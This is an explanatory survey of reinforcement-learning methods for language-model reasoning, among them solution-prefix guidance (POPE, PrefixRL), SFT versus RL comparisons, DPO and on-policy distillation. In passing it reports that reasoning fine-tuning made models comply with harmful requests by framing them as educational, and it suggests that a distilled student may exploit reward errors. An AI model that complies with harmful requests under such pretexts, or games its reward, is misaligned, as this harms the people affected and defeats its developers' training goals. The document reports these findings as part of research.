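Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected 256 mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They first tried several remedies that needed no guide.

An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Adding this bonus barely changed the number of problems the model could solve, and the entropy soon grew out of control. A solution of thousands of tokens needs many sensible choices in a row, and more randomness at every token makes such a sequence less likely. The researchers also relaxed PPO's clipping so that rare successes could change the model more, but this increased entropy too. They suggest that one update on an unusual solution makes the model less sure of its normal choices without teaching it the new solution, so its later attempts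 become more random.

Training directly for pass@k did no better. This objective rewards a group of answers for containing at least one success, so it still gives no signal when all of them fail. When one succeeds, the failed answers get some of the credit, which weakens the contrast between success and failure that the model learns from.

Qu and colleagues added 256 easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, because it might learn skills from them that it could combine on harder ones. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. Adding problems with a 60% success rate worked even less well.

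They attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving a model on tasks where it already earns reward, at the expense of tasks where it doesn't. To isolate the effect, they trained on one hard problem and one easy problem together. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower, while adding a closely related easy problem helped slightly. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so the difference came from their content.

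Easy problems can interfere with hard ones through shared weights, but *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that GRPO would favour easier problems even without interference. For a problem with success rate $p$ and large groups of rollouts, GRPO's average push on the log-odds of success is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%, so the harder problem improves more slowly even if the two are unrelated. In a large mixture, the hard problems also make up a smaller share of the prompts.

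Training on hard problems can also interfere with performance on easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training only on hard problems improved pass@k, but after long training the model gradually forgot easy problems and its pass@1 fell. Training only on easy problems reduced pass@k.

### POPE: starting from part of a human solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) adds the beginning of a human-written solution to each hard problem. To choose how much to include, Qu and colleagues tried cutting the solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the starting model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt includes an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. Half the hard prompts include this help.

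The human text is always part of the prompt, so the model never learns to imitate it. The model gets rewards only for what it writes afterwards. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16, in that order, when the models answer without help.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6%, 7.4% | 48.1%, 77.3% | 29.1%, 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6%, 32.9% | 49.6%, 81.4% | 31.0%, 63.8% |
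| Hard, with guide | 15.5%, 42.5% | 53.1%, 82.6% | 37.8%, 67.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 57.2%, 82.5% | 37.2%, 62.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with guide | 14.3%, 38.9% | 58.8%, 83.9% | 38.1%, 67.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 61.9%, 83.8% | 37.0%, 60.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guide | 14.0%, 36.4% | 62.0%, 84.3% | 40.5%, 70.4% |

Qu and colleagues highlight the result on AIME 2025, where POPE with 256 easy problems raised pass@1 from 48% to over 58% and pass@16 from 77% to over 83%. Little of this gain came from the guide, because the same mixture without it reached 57.2% and 82.5%. The guide's effect is much clearer on HMMT, a harder competition, where it added 10 points to pass@16 in the largest mixture. It also prevented most of the damage that easy problems did to learning on the hard set. However, the model had trained on the hard set, so its scores there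 don't measure how well it handles new problems.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone still reached 13.6% pass@1. Adding the guide raised pass@1 by only 2 points but pass@16 by nearly 10. A problem with no success in 128 attempts can still have a success rate of half a percent, so continued sampling will sometimes find a solution to reinforce.

### How practice with help carries over

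Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by imagining a set of partial solutions from which the model could succeed. The guide starts the model at one of these points, and the model learns to finish from there. To solve the problem without the guide, it then only has to reach one of those points, or one close enough.

Suppose a model reaches such a point by itself in 0.5% of attempts and finishes correctly from there 20% of the time, so it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts. If guided practice raises the finishing rate to 80%, the overall rate rises to 0.4%, even though the model begins its solutions as before. The chance of a success in eight unguided rollouts rises from 0.8% to 3.2%. That is still low, but ordinary training can reinforce the opening of each successful solution.

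The two kinds of attempt also overlap more than this example assumes. Models trained to reason at length often rework earlier steps. When a model does this after an opening written by a human, it practises earlier parts of the solution in its own words.

To test this explanation, the researchers instead told the model to continue the opening without repeating or paraphrasing it. The model then solved more of the hard problems when given the opening but fewer without it. This is good evidence that reworking the opening helps the model transfer what it learns to problems it must solve without guidance.

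### PrefixRL: reusing earlier successes

POPE needs human solutions, but PrefixRL, introduced by Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reuse your FLOPs*, takes its openings from correct attempts by the model itself or by another model. They chose 1,000 problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They sampled until they had one correct solution to each problem, then made three openings from each solution by cutting it at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trained on the 3,000 resulting prompts and the 1,000 original ones, and the openings did not contribute to the gradient.

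Finding the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.1%. But this search happens only once, while ordinary training keeps generating rollouts for the same problem and rarely succeeds. PrefixRL also saves computation because the model writes only the remainder of each solution. The average training batch required less than half as many generated tokens as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

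The strongest alternative was SFT on the same correct solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, counting the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher, or over three times as high. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage was 30 points. Openings written by the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

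Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL raised the Llama model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 38.2% to 61.3%. Its lead grew with the number of attempts, to 18 points at 8 attempts and 28 at 64. Yue and colleagues found that the lead from ordinary training shrank with more attempts, although the PrefixRL test stopped at 64.

### What the theory of PrefixRL guarantees

Training on altered problems could teach a model something other than how to solve the originals. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for PrefixRL's combined objective is also the best policy for the original problems. They assume that every saved solution is correct and that the model could represent a policy that reproduces all of them. Such a policy gets a reward of 1 on every problem, with or without an opening. Since 1 is the maximum, any policy with the highest total reward must also get 1 on every problem,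 including the originals. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

A further result bounds how far training falls short after $T$ updates, each based on $N$ completions. With high probability, the gap to the best policy is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, p_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that reproduces the saved solutions, $p_0$ is the starting model, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The left term shrinks with more updates, and the right term shrinks with more completions per update. Quadrupling both the updates and the completions per update roughly halves the bound.

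Setlur and colleagues estimate the divergence as roughly $\log R$ if it took at most $R$ attempts to find each solution, or about 7 nats for 1,000 attempts. That estimate is right for a policy that writes all of the starting model's correct answers in their usual proportions. But the theorem assumes a policy that always writes the one saved solution, and its divergence is that solution's negative log-probability. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the divergence is over 1,000 nats, so the bound can be much weaker than the estimate suggests.

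The PrefixRL paper also constructs an extreme case in which PrefixRL does better than ordinary reinforcement learning by at least $1 - TN e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $TN$ is the number of completions sampled. In this case only one sequence of tokens earns a reward, so ordinary training has to find it by chance. PrefixRL can first learn the last token from an opening that lacks only that token, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. For 50 tokens and a billion completions, the difference is 1 to within a trillionth. The example doesn't show that the advantage is usually this large. Unlike the algorithm in the experiments, the one analysed fits a value function and draws new openings in every round.

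### Learning openings that were never trained

Training only on prompts that included the opening of a solution also improved the model on the original problems, an effect called back-generalisation. This was the most surprising result, and the theory doesn't explain it. Accuracy rose first for openings about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and finally with no opening at all. When training used only very long openings, this last improvement took up to 800 updates.

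The model did more than memorise the solutions it saw. For one problem, many of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's completions did too. During training, the model used this theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of its completions. The same change appeared early in its answers to the original problem, which it had not been trained on.

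Setlur and colleagues conclude that joining a learned ending to an old opening can't be the whole explanation. Because the same weights produce every part of an answer, learning how to finish also changes how the model begins. This fits the POPE results, where reworking earlier steps strengthened the transfer. The detailed evidence covers only two problems, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

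A solution in the prompt seems to help mainly when it is related to the problem being trained on. In another test, the researchers trained the model on a hard problem while the prompt also contained a different problem and its solution. When the two problems shared a strategy, pass@4 reached 63% on the trained problem and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary training on the trained problem alone reached 18%. Adding an unrelated problem and its solution made little difference.

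### How much of the solution to show

A longer opening makes success more likely but leaves less for the model to learn. The right length also changes as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length during training to keep the success rate near 50%. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. In the last fifth of training, the method shortens the openings to nothing.

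Beliaev tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on difficult problems that it hadn't trained on. Its pass@1 started at 22.8% and rose to 30.1% with GRPO, 36.2% with PrefixRL and 48.2% with the adjustable openings, all with the same training computation. The model also learned to solve about 17% of the training problems that it had previously failed in all 16 attempts. The comparison doesn't count the computation used to choose the initial length. Beliaev, an independent researcher, has not released the code or detailed data, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

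Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, argue that the success rate alone is the wrong target. They want the training text to resemble correct answers that the model would write itself. If the program uses the original solution whenever the model fails to complete an opening, the KL divergence from those answers is

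$$D_{\text{solution}} - dS + (1-d)\log(1-d)$$

Here $D_{\text{solution}}$ is the divergence from training on the original solution alone, $d$ is the chance that the model finishes correctly in a different way, and $S$ is the negative log-probability of the part of the solution left out. The last term never exceeds 0.37 in magnitude, so the best opening is close to the one with the highest $dS$. Suppose a short opening leaves 300 nats and works 10% of the time, a medium one leaves 100 nats and works 40% of the time, and a long one leaves 20 nats and works 90% of the time. The products are 30, 40 and 18, so the medium opening is best even though the long one succeeds more often.

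The method learns which opening lengths give the highest product and uses openings only when all eight ordinary rollouts fail. On five competitions with 30 problems each, pass@12 rose from GRPO's 64.0% to 67.3% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 62.7% to 70.0% for an eight-billion-parameter one. The strongest other guided method reached 66.7% and 67.3%, so the new method's lead was one problem out of 150 for the smaller model and four for the larger. Making the same extra attempts without an opening scored 60.0% on the smaller model, below ordinary GRPO. Extra correct answers should not lower the score, so differences of a few points may be noise.

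### Guiding the model without copying the guide

These methods also differ in how the update treats the borrowed text. POPE, PrefixRL and Beliaev's method give it no gradient. Wang and colleagues train on the whole answer, including the opening, as if the model had written it from the original question. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses the opening only to produce the rollout. It then computes the update for the original prompt and corrects for the rollout having a different probability without the opening.

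Training models to copy entire solutions has worked poorly in these experiments. SFT on the human solutions from POPE lowered the model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. When Wang and colleagues put the original solution into failed groups without any new completions, pass@12 on the smaller model was only 56.7%. Human solutions are often short and skip the checking that these models rely on, so a model that imitates them may stop working in a way that suits it.

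A reference solution can also contain mistakes. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this in a simulation in which hard problems required four decisions that the starting policy had no preference about. GRPO solved 99.1% of easy problems and none of the hard ones. Training directly on a flawed reference solved 12.8% of the hard problems, because the policy learned the errors too. When the program used the reference only to help generate answers and kept those that passed a check, accuracy reached 99.5%. It needed only about seven such answers per run because the same decisions recurred across problems, which rarely happens so regularly in real problems.

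Qu and colleagues expect guidance to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to follow the opening it is given at all. The 2026 language-model experiments described here mostly concern mathematics, where a program can confirm that an opening leads to the right answer. Essays and stories cannot be checked this way, but openings could still be taken from highly rated texts.

### Guides weaker than the model

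A weaker model can guide a stronger one, even without the correct answer. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. For 20% of the prompts, a one-billion-parameter Llama model or a two-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the first steps of the solution.

These openings differed from what the Qwen models usually wrote and made their predictions of what came next less certain. The program cut each opening just before the starting model's uncertainty dropped most sharply, so the larger model still had to produce most of the solution. Some openings were misleading, so the average training reward was lower than with GRPO alone. But entropy fell more slowly, and more groups contained both right and wrong answers.

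The trained models did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO in most tests, and their advantage in pass@k grew with the number of attempts. This fits the guarantee for PPO++, which depends on the states a guide visits rather than the quality of its finished answers. A weak model can begin a solution in a way the stronger model no longer generates, and the stronger model can then continue from it to test whether the approach works.

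## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Training a model to copy whole solutions worked poorly in the experiments on guides, but supervised fine-tuning is more closely related to reinforcement learning than that result suggests. *DeepSeekMath* showed that the two methods differ in where the training text comes from and how much weight each piece of text gets.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers

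In filtered SFT, also called rejection sampling, a program samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a prompt with probability $q$. The REINFORCE gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = q\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

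The average on the right is the direction in which SFT on correct answers (filtered SFT) moves the model. Wrong answers add nothing to it because their reward is 0. The first step of filtered SFT is therefore a REINFORCE step without a baseline.

A prompt's weight depends on how many of its correct answers the program keeps. If it keeps them all, the weight is proportional to the success rate $q$, as in REINFORCE. If it keeps one per prompt, the factor $q$ disappears, and training maximises $\log q$. The table shows the average push on the log-odds of success. The GRPO values assume large groups of rollouts.

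| Success rate | All correct answers kept (REINFORCE) | GRPO | One correct answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Keeping one correct answer per prompt gives hard problems far more weight, but finding one takes 100 attempts on average when the success rate is 1%.

GRPO also pushes the model away from wrong answers, but for a single prompt this acts only as a baseline, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. A bigger difference is that developers usually collect the correct answers once and then train on them for many steps. As the model changes, those answers come from an increasingly outdated version of it, and training on them is no longer equivalent to REINFORCE. In earlier experiments, fresh answers led to better mathematics results and less forgetting.

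*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about SPIN, which trains a model to prefer example answers to its own. In a linear version of SPIN, the gradient term that pushes the model away from its own answers is the REINFORCE gradient with the same reward for every answer, so this term averages to zero, leaving exactly the SFT gradient.

### Direct preference optimisation

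In the summarisation and InstructGPT experiments, reinforcement learning beat SFT, but it used tens of thousands of human comparisons that SFT did not. A fairer test would give both methods the same comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this possible because it uses an ordinary supervised loss to train the policy on comparisons.

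DPO relies on the link between a reward and its best policy under a KL penalty, $R = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, which means that every policy is the best one for some reward. In a Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels. DPO puts the policy's own log-ratios where the reward model's scores would go:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

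As in the reward model's loss, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training needs no new samples. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.14, so the policy predicts the person's choice with 53% probability, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. To predict the choice with 73% probability, the policy would have to raise the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times its value at the start of training.

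### Why a separate reward model might add nothing

DPO is much simpler than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Swamy and colleagues point out that, in theory, the more complex method should have no advantage. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to score new texts from the policy adds no human judgements.

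They also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and reward models can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies. Without a reference model, a policy's score for an answer is the answer's log-probability. If reward models can express only scores of this kind, the one that best fits the comparisons is $\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the policy that best fits them directly. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then produces the policy proportional to the exponential of the reward, which is $\hat{p}$ again. With a reference model, the same argument shows that the result equals DPO's, provided that the model can represent the best policy. The equivalence does not depend on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

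The proof concerns rewards learned from a fixed dataset. A program that runs tests on new code provides information that was not in any dataset, so reinforcement learning with a verifier can have an advantage that the proof does not address.

### Testing the explanations on summaries

In practice, training a reward model first usually works better than training the policy directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Ordinary (offline) DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, which started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both methods used the same optimiser with the same settings.

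Online DPO from the fine-tuned model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same when both used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, again without new human data. The policy generated its summaries only once, before training on them, so the experiment tests one large round of on-policy training rather than continuous reinforcement learning.

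The researchers then checked several possible explanations:

- **A better penalty for drift.** Both methods used the same regulariser, so this can't account for the whole gap.
- **Easier optimisation with more samples.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The online round on top of offline DPO still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries.
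- **Better judgement of unfamiliar text.** Reward models that score the whole text did pick better summaries from new samples than policies used as reward models. But they were also more accurate on familiar text, which still needs an explanation.

They favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than writing. In a maze, for example, it is easier to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model only has to judge finished texts, while a policy trained with DPO has to learn the value of every next token, which depends on everything that might follow it. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model can be accurate when the directly trained policy is not. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than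 all possible policies.

This makes testable predictions. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough, and reward models much smaller than the policy did pick the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones. The gap should also disappear when judging is no simpler than writing, which the researchers tested in two ways. When the model wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, online DPO improved the win rate by only about one point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, online DPO brought no improvement. A judge that knows the ROUGE-L score of any summary must effectively know the reference summary, and a writer with that knowledge could copy it. An extra pass of offline DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the score had not already reached its maximum.

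These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But the two-word task also used preferences from GPT-4o instead of people, and its summaries may not differ much in quality. The experiments cover one kind of writing and fairly small models. They support the idea that reward models help because judging is easier than writing, but they don't show how much of the gap this explains for other kinds of writing or larger models.

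### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the benefits of reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks, using a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rules, while SFT made them worse.

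Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models with each method on the same data and found a similar contrast. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and 71.4% with reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

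The researchers also decomposed the models' internal activations into features they could compare across models. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the existing ones more gradually. When the researchers disabled a small set of features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, the model did worse on unrelated tasks. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model and forgets less.

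### Giving both methods the same amount of data

In November 2026, Hou and colleagues argued that such comparisons give SFT too little data. Reinforcement learning might use eight rollouts per problem, while SFT trains on one example answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve broader reasoning benchmarks covering areas such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

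Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general reasoning score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning used answers from either a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or the model already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Examples or rollouts | General reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 138,000 | 43.8 |
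| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

With one answer per problem, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but lagged behind in general reasoning. With as many answers as reinforcement learning had rollouts, SFT caught up, and the 90–10 mixture came out 0.6 points ahead. But each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and each method had only one training run, so the result is best read as a tie. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gave similar results, scoring 42.5 with reinforcement learning and 42.6 with the best mixture.

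The tie also depends on earlier reinforcement learning. Nearly all the answers in the best mixture came from the RL-trained model, and a model fine-tuned on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B scored only 36.7. The experiment shows that SFT can transfer the gains of reinforcement learning to another copy of the starting model, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

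About 98,600 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, and SFT trained on them in full. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contained useful reasoning. When they had another model check 10,000 wrong answers from each source, it judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones made no clear difference to the general reasoning score.

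The larger datasets also contained more rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions. The RL-trained model's data covered 132 of them with eight answers per problem and 101 with one. When the researchers removed the rarer methods from the training data, the resulting model used them successfully 40 times instead of 108 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. They also analysed a one-layer network in which reinforcement learning makes all correct answers equally likely, while SFT leaves the rare ones less likely. Unlike a real model, that network starts with all answers equally likely, so the analysis probably overstates how well reinforcement learning preserves rare methods.

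### Very low scores and answer format

Some of the scores behind these averages look suspiciously low. Questions on MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so random guessing gets about 10%, and a model that had only forgotten the material should do about as well. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B, and three mixtures scored between 0.7% and 3.8%. The likely reason is that the grading program often couldn't find an answer in the form it expected, although the researchers don't report testing this.

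Two of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for most of the difference. Across all twelve, the RL-trained model scores 5.0 points higher than the model fine-tuned on one RL-generated answer per problem. Without those two, the lead is 1.6 points, and the 70–30 mixture scores 44.5, against 44.7 for the RL-trained model.

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may also come from learning to state an answer clearly rather than learning to reason about new subjects. The starting model scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%. The same doubt applies to CommonsenseQA, where the smaller model that Shi and colleagues used scored 20.1% before any training. Each question has five options, so guessing would give about 20%.

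### Longer training and better examples

SFT can also look worse than it is because training stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores had risen a lot, but some of its other scores had barely risen or had fallen. Over eight passes, many of the other scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. The model's answers became much longer during the dip and shorter again as the scores recovered.

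The kind of example mattered as well. The table shows results after eight passes, including training on the number puzzle Countdown.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
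| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions (NuminaMath) | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning about a simple number puzzle improved models' performance in programming and science. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models learned a transferable way of working, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. MMLU-Pro scores rose by more than 12 points after SFT on mathematics, so such training doesn't have to lower them. Smaller models benefited less and tended to copy the length of the example solutions without learning the skill. The reasoning examples also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after justifying them as educational.

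These comparisons are all between versions of SFT, so they show that SFT can generalise but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. They also seem to conflict with the results on dataset size. Ren and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, scoring 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same computation, repeating fewer answers worked worse than using more distinct ones. One possible reason is that the long solutions in Ren's study came from a much stronger model and were hard to imitate in a single pass, whereas the answers in Hou's study came from an RL-trained model and were already close to the student's own writing.

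### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation combines features of both methods. As in reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the student) writes the text. As in SFT, it gets feedback on every token, because a stronger teacher model reads the student's text and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training minimises the KL divergence between the student and the teacher $p_T$ on the student's own text:

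$$L_{\text{OPD}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

In practice, programs often use the negative of each log-ratio as the token's advantage:

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 40%, the advantage is +0.69. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 10%, the advantage is −1.61. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in GRPO. The developer doesn't need a verifier, but does need access to the teacher's probabilities.

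Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Adding and subtracting the log-probability under any reference model turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is how much more likely the teacher is to write the answer than the reference model is, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy under this objective is the teacher itself, so perfect training would make the student as good as the teacher but no better.

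### Two ceilings for small students

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested these limits by training Qwen3 students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters on feedback from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. It compared each student's pass@1 after training with the share of problems it could solve within 32 or 48 attempts before training. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests for models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

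| Student's parameters | pass@1 before | Solved in many attempts before | pass@1 after | Teacher's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |

In all 27 combinations of student, test and training method, the student's pass@1 after training was lower than the score it could reach with many attempts before training. Small students also stayed further below the teacher than large ones did. Most of the improvement came from problems the students could already solve sometimes, much as Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

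Still, exceeding the first ceiling would be remarkable, because a student would have to solve more problems on its first attempt than it previously solved in dozens of attempts. The range of problems a student could solve did sometimes grow. On AIME 2026, a four-billion-parameter student that reasoned before answering solved 70% of the problems in 48 attempts, up from 40%.

The smallest reasoning students also stopped finishing their answers. Early in training, the share of responses in which the 0.6-billion-parameter student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. The teacher's predictions agreed with most of the places where this student ended its reasoning. But in a typical response that ran on to the length limit, the teacher never gave the end marker a probability above about one in ten million, so its feedback never pushed the student to end these responses, even though many already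 contained the right value.

### Students that pass their teachers

Yang and colleagues tried to go past the teacher by multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The best policy is then proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the teacher 60%. If there are only two possible answers, $\lambda = 1$ matches the teacher's 60%, while $\lambda = 1.25$ goes beyond it to 70%. If the teacher had instead become more confident in a wrong answer, $\lambda = 1.25$ would increase that confidence further.

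The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. In the first row, the student's teachers were two copies of itself, one improved by reinforcement learning in mathematics and the other in programming.

| Student and teacher | Before | SFT on teacher's answers | On-policy distillation | With λ = 1.25 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, RL-trained copies | 15.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
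| 4 billion, 30-billion-parameter teacher | 15.4% | 35.1% | 42.6% | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 30-billion-parameter teacher | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 59.7% |

On-policy distillation beat SFT in every comparison, and by much more when the teacher was a larger model. The student outperformed its teacher only when the two were the same size. A student that learned from the mathematics teacher alone reached 48.0%, while the teacher reached 46.9% after another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A factor of 1.5 could make training unstable, perhaps because the student began to exploit errors in the reward.

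Students can also outperform a much larger teacher for a while without any such factor. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained small Gemma and Qwen models as agents on tasks that need many actions in a row. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a Gemma student started with a 16.5% success rate, compared with 68.9% for its 31-billion-parameter teacher. The student peaked at 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

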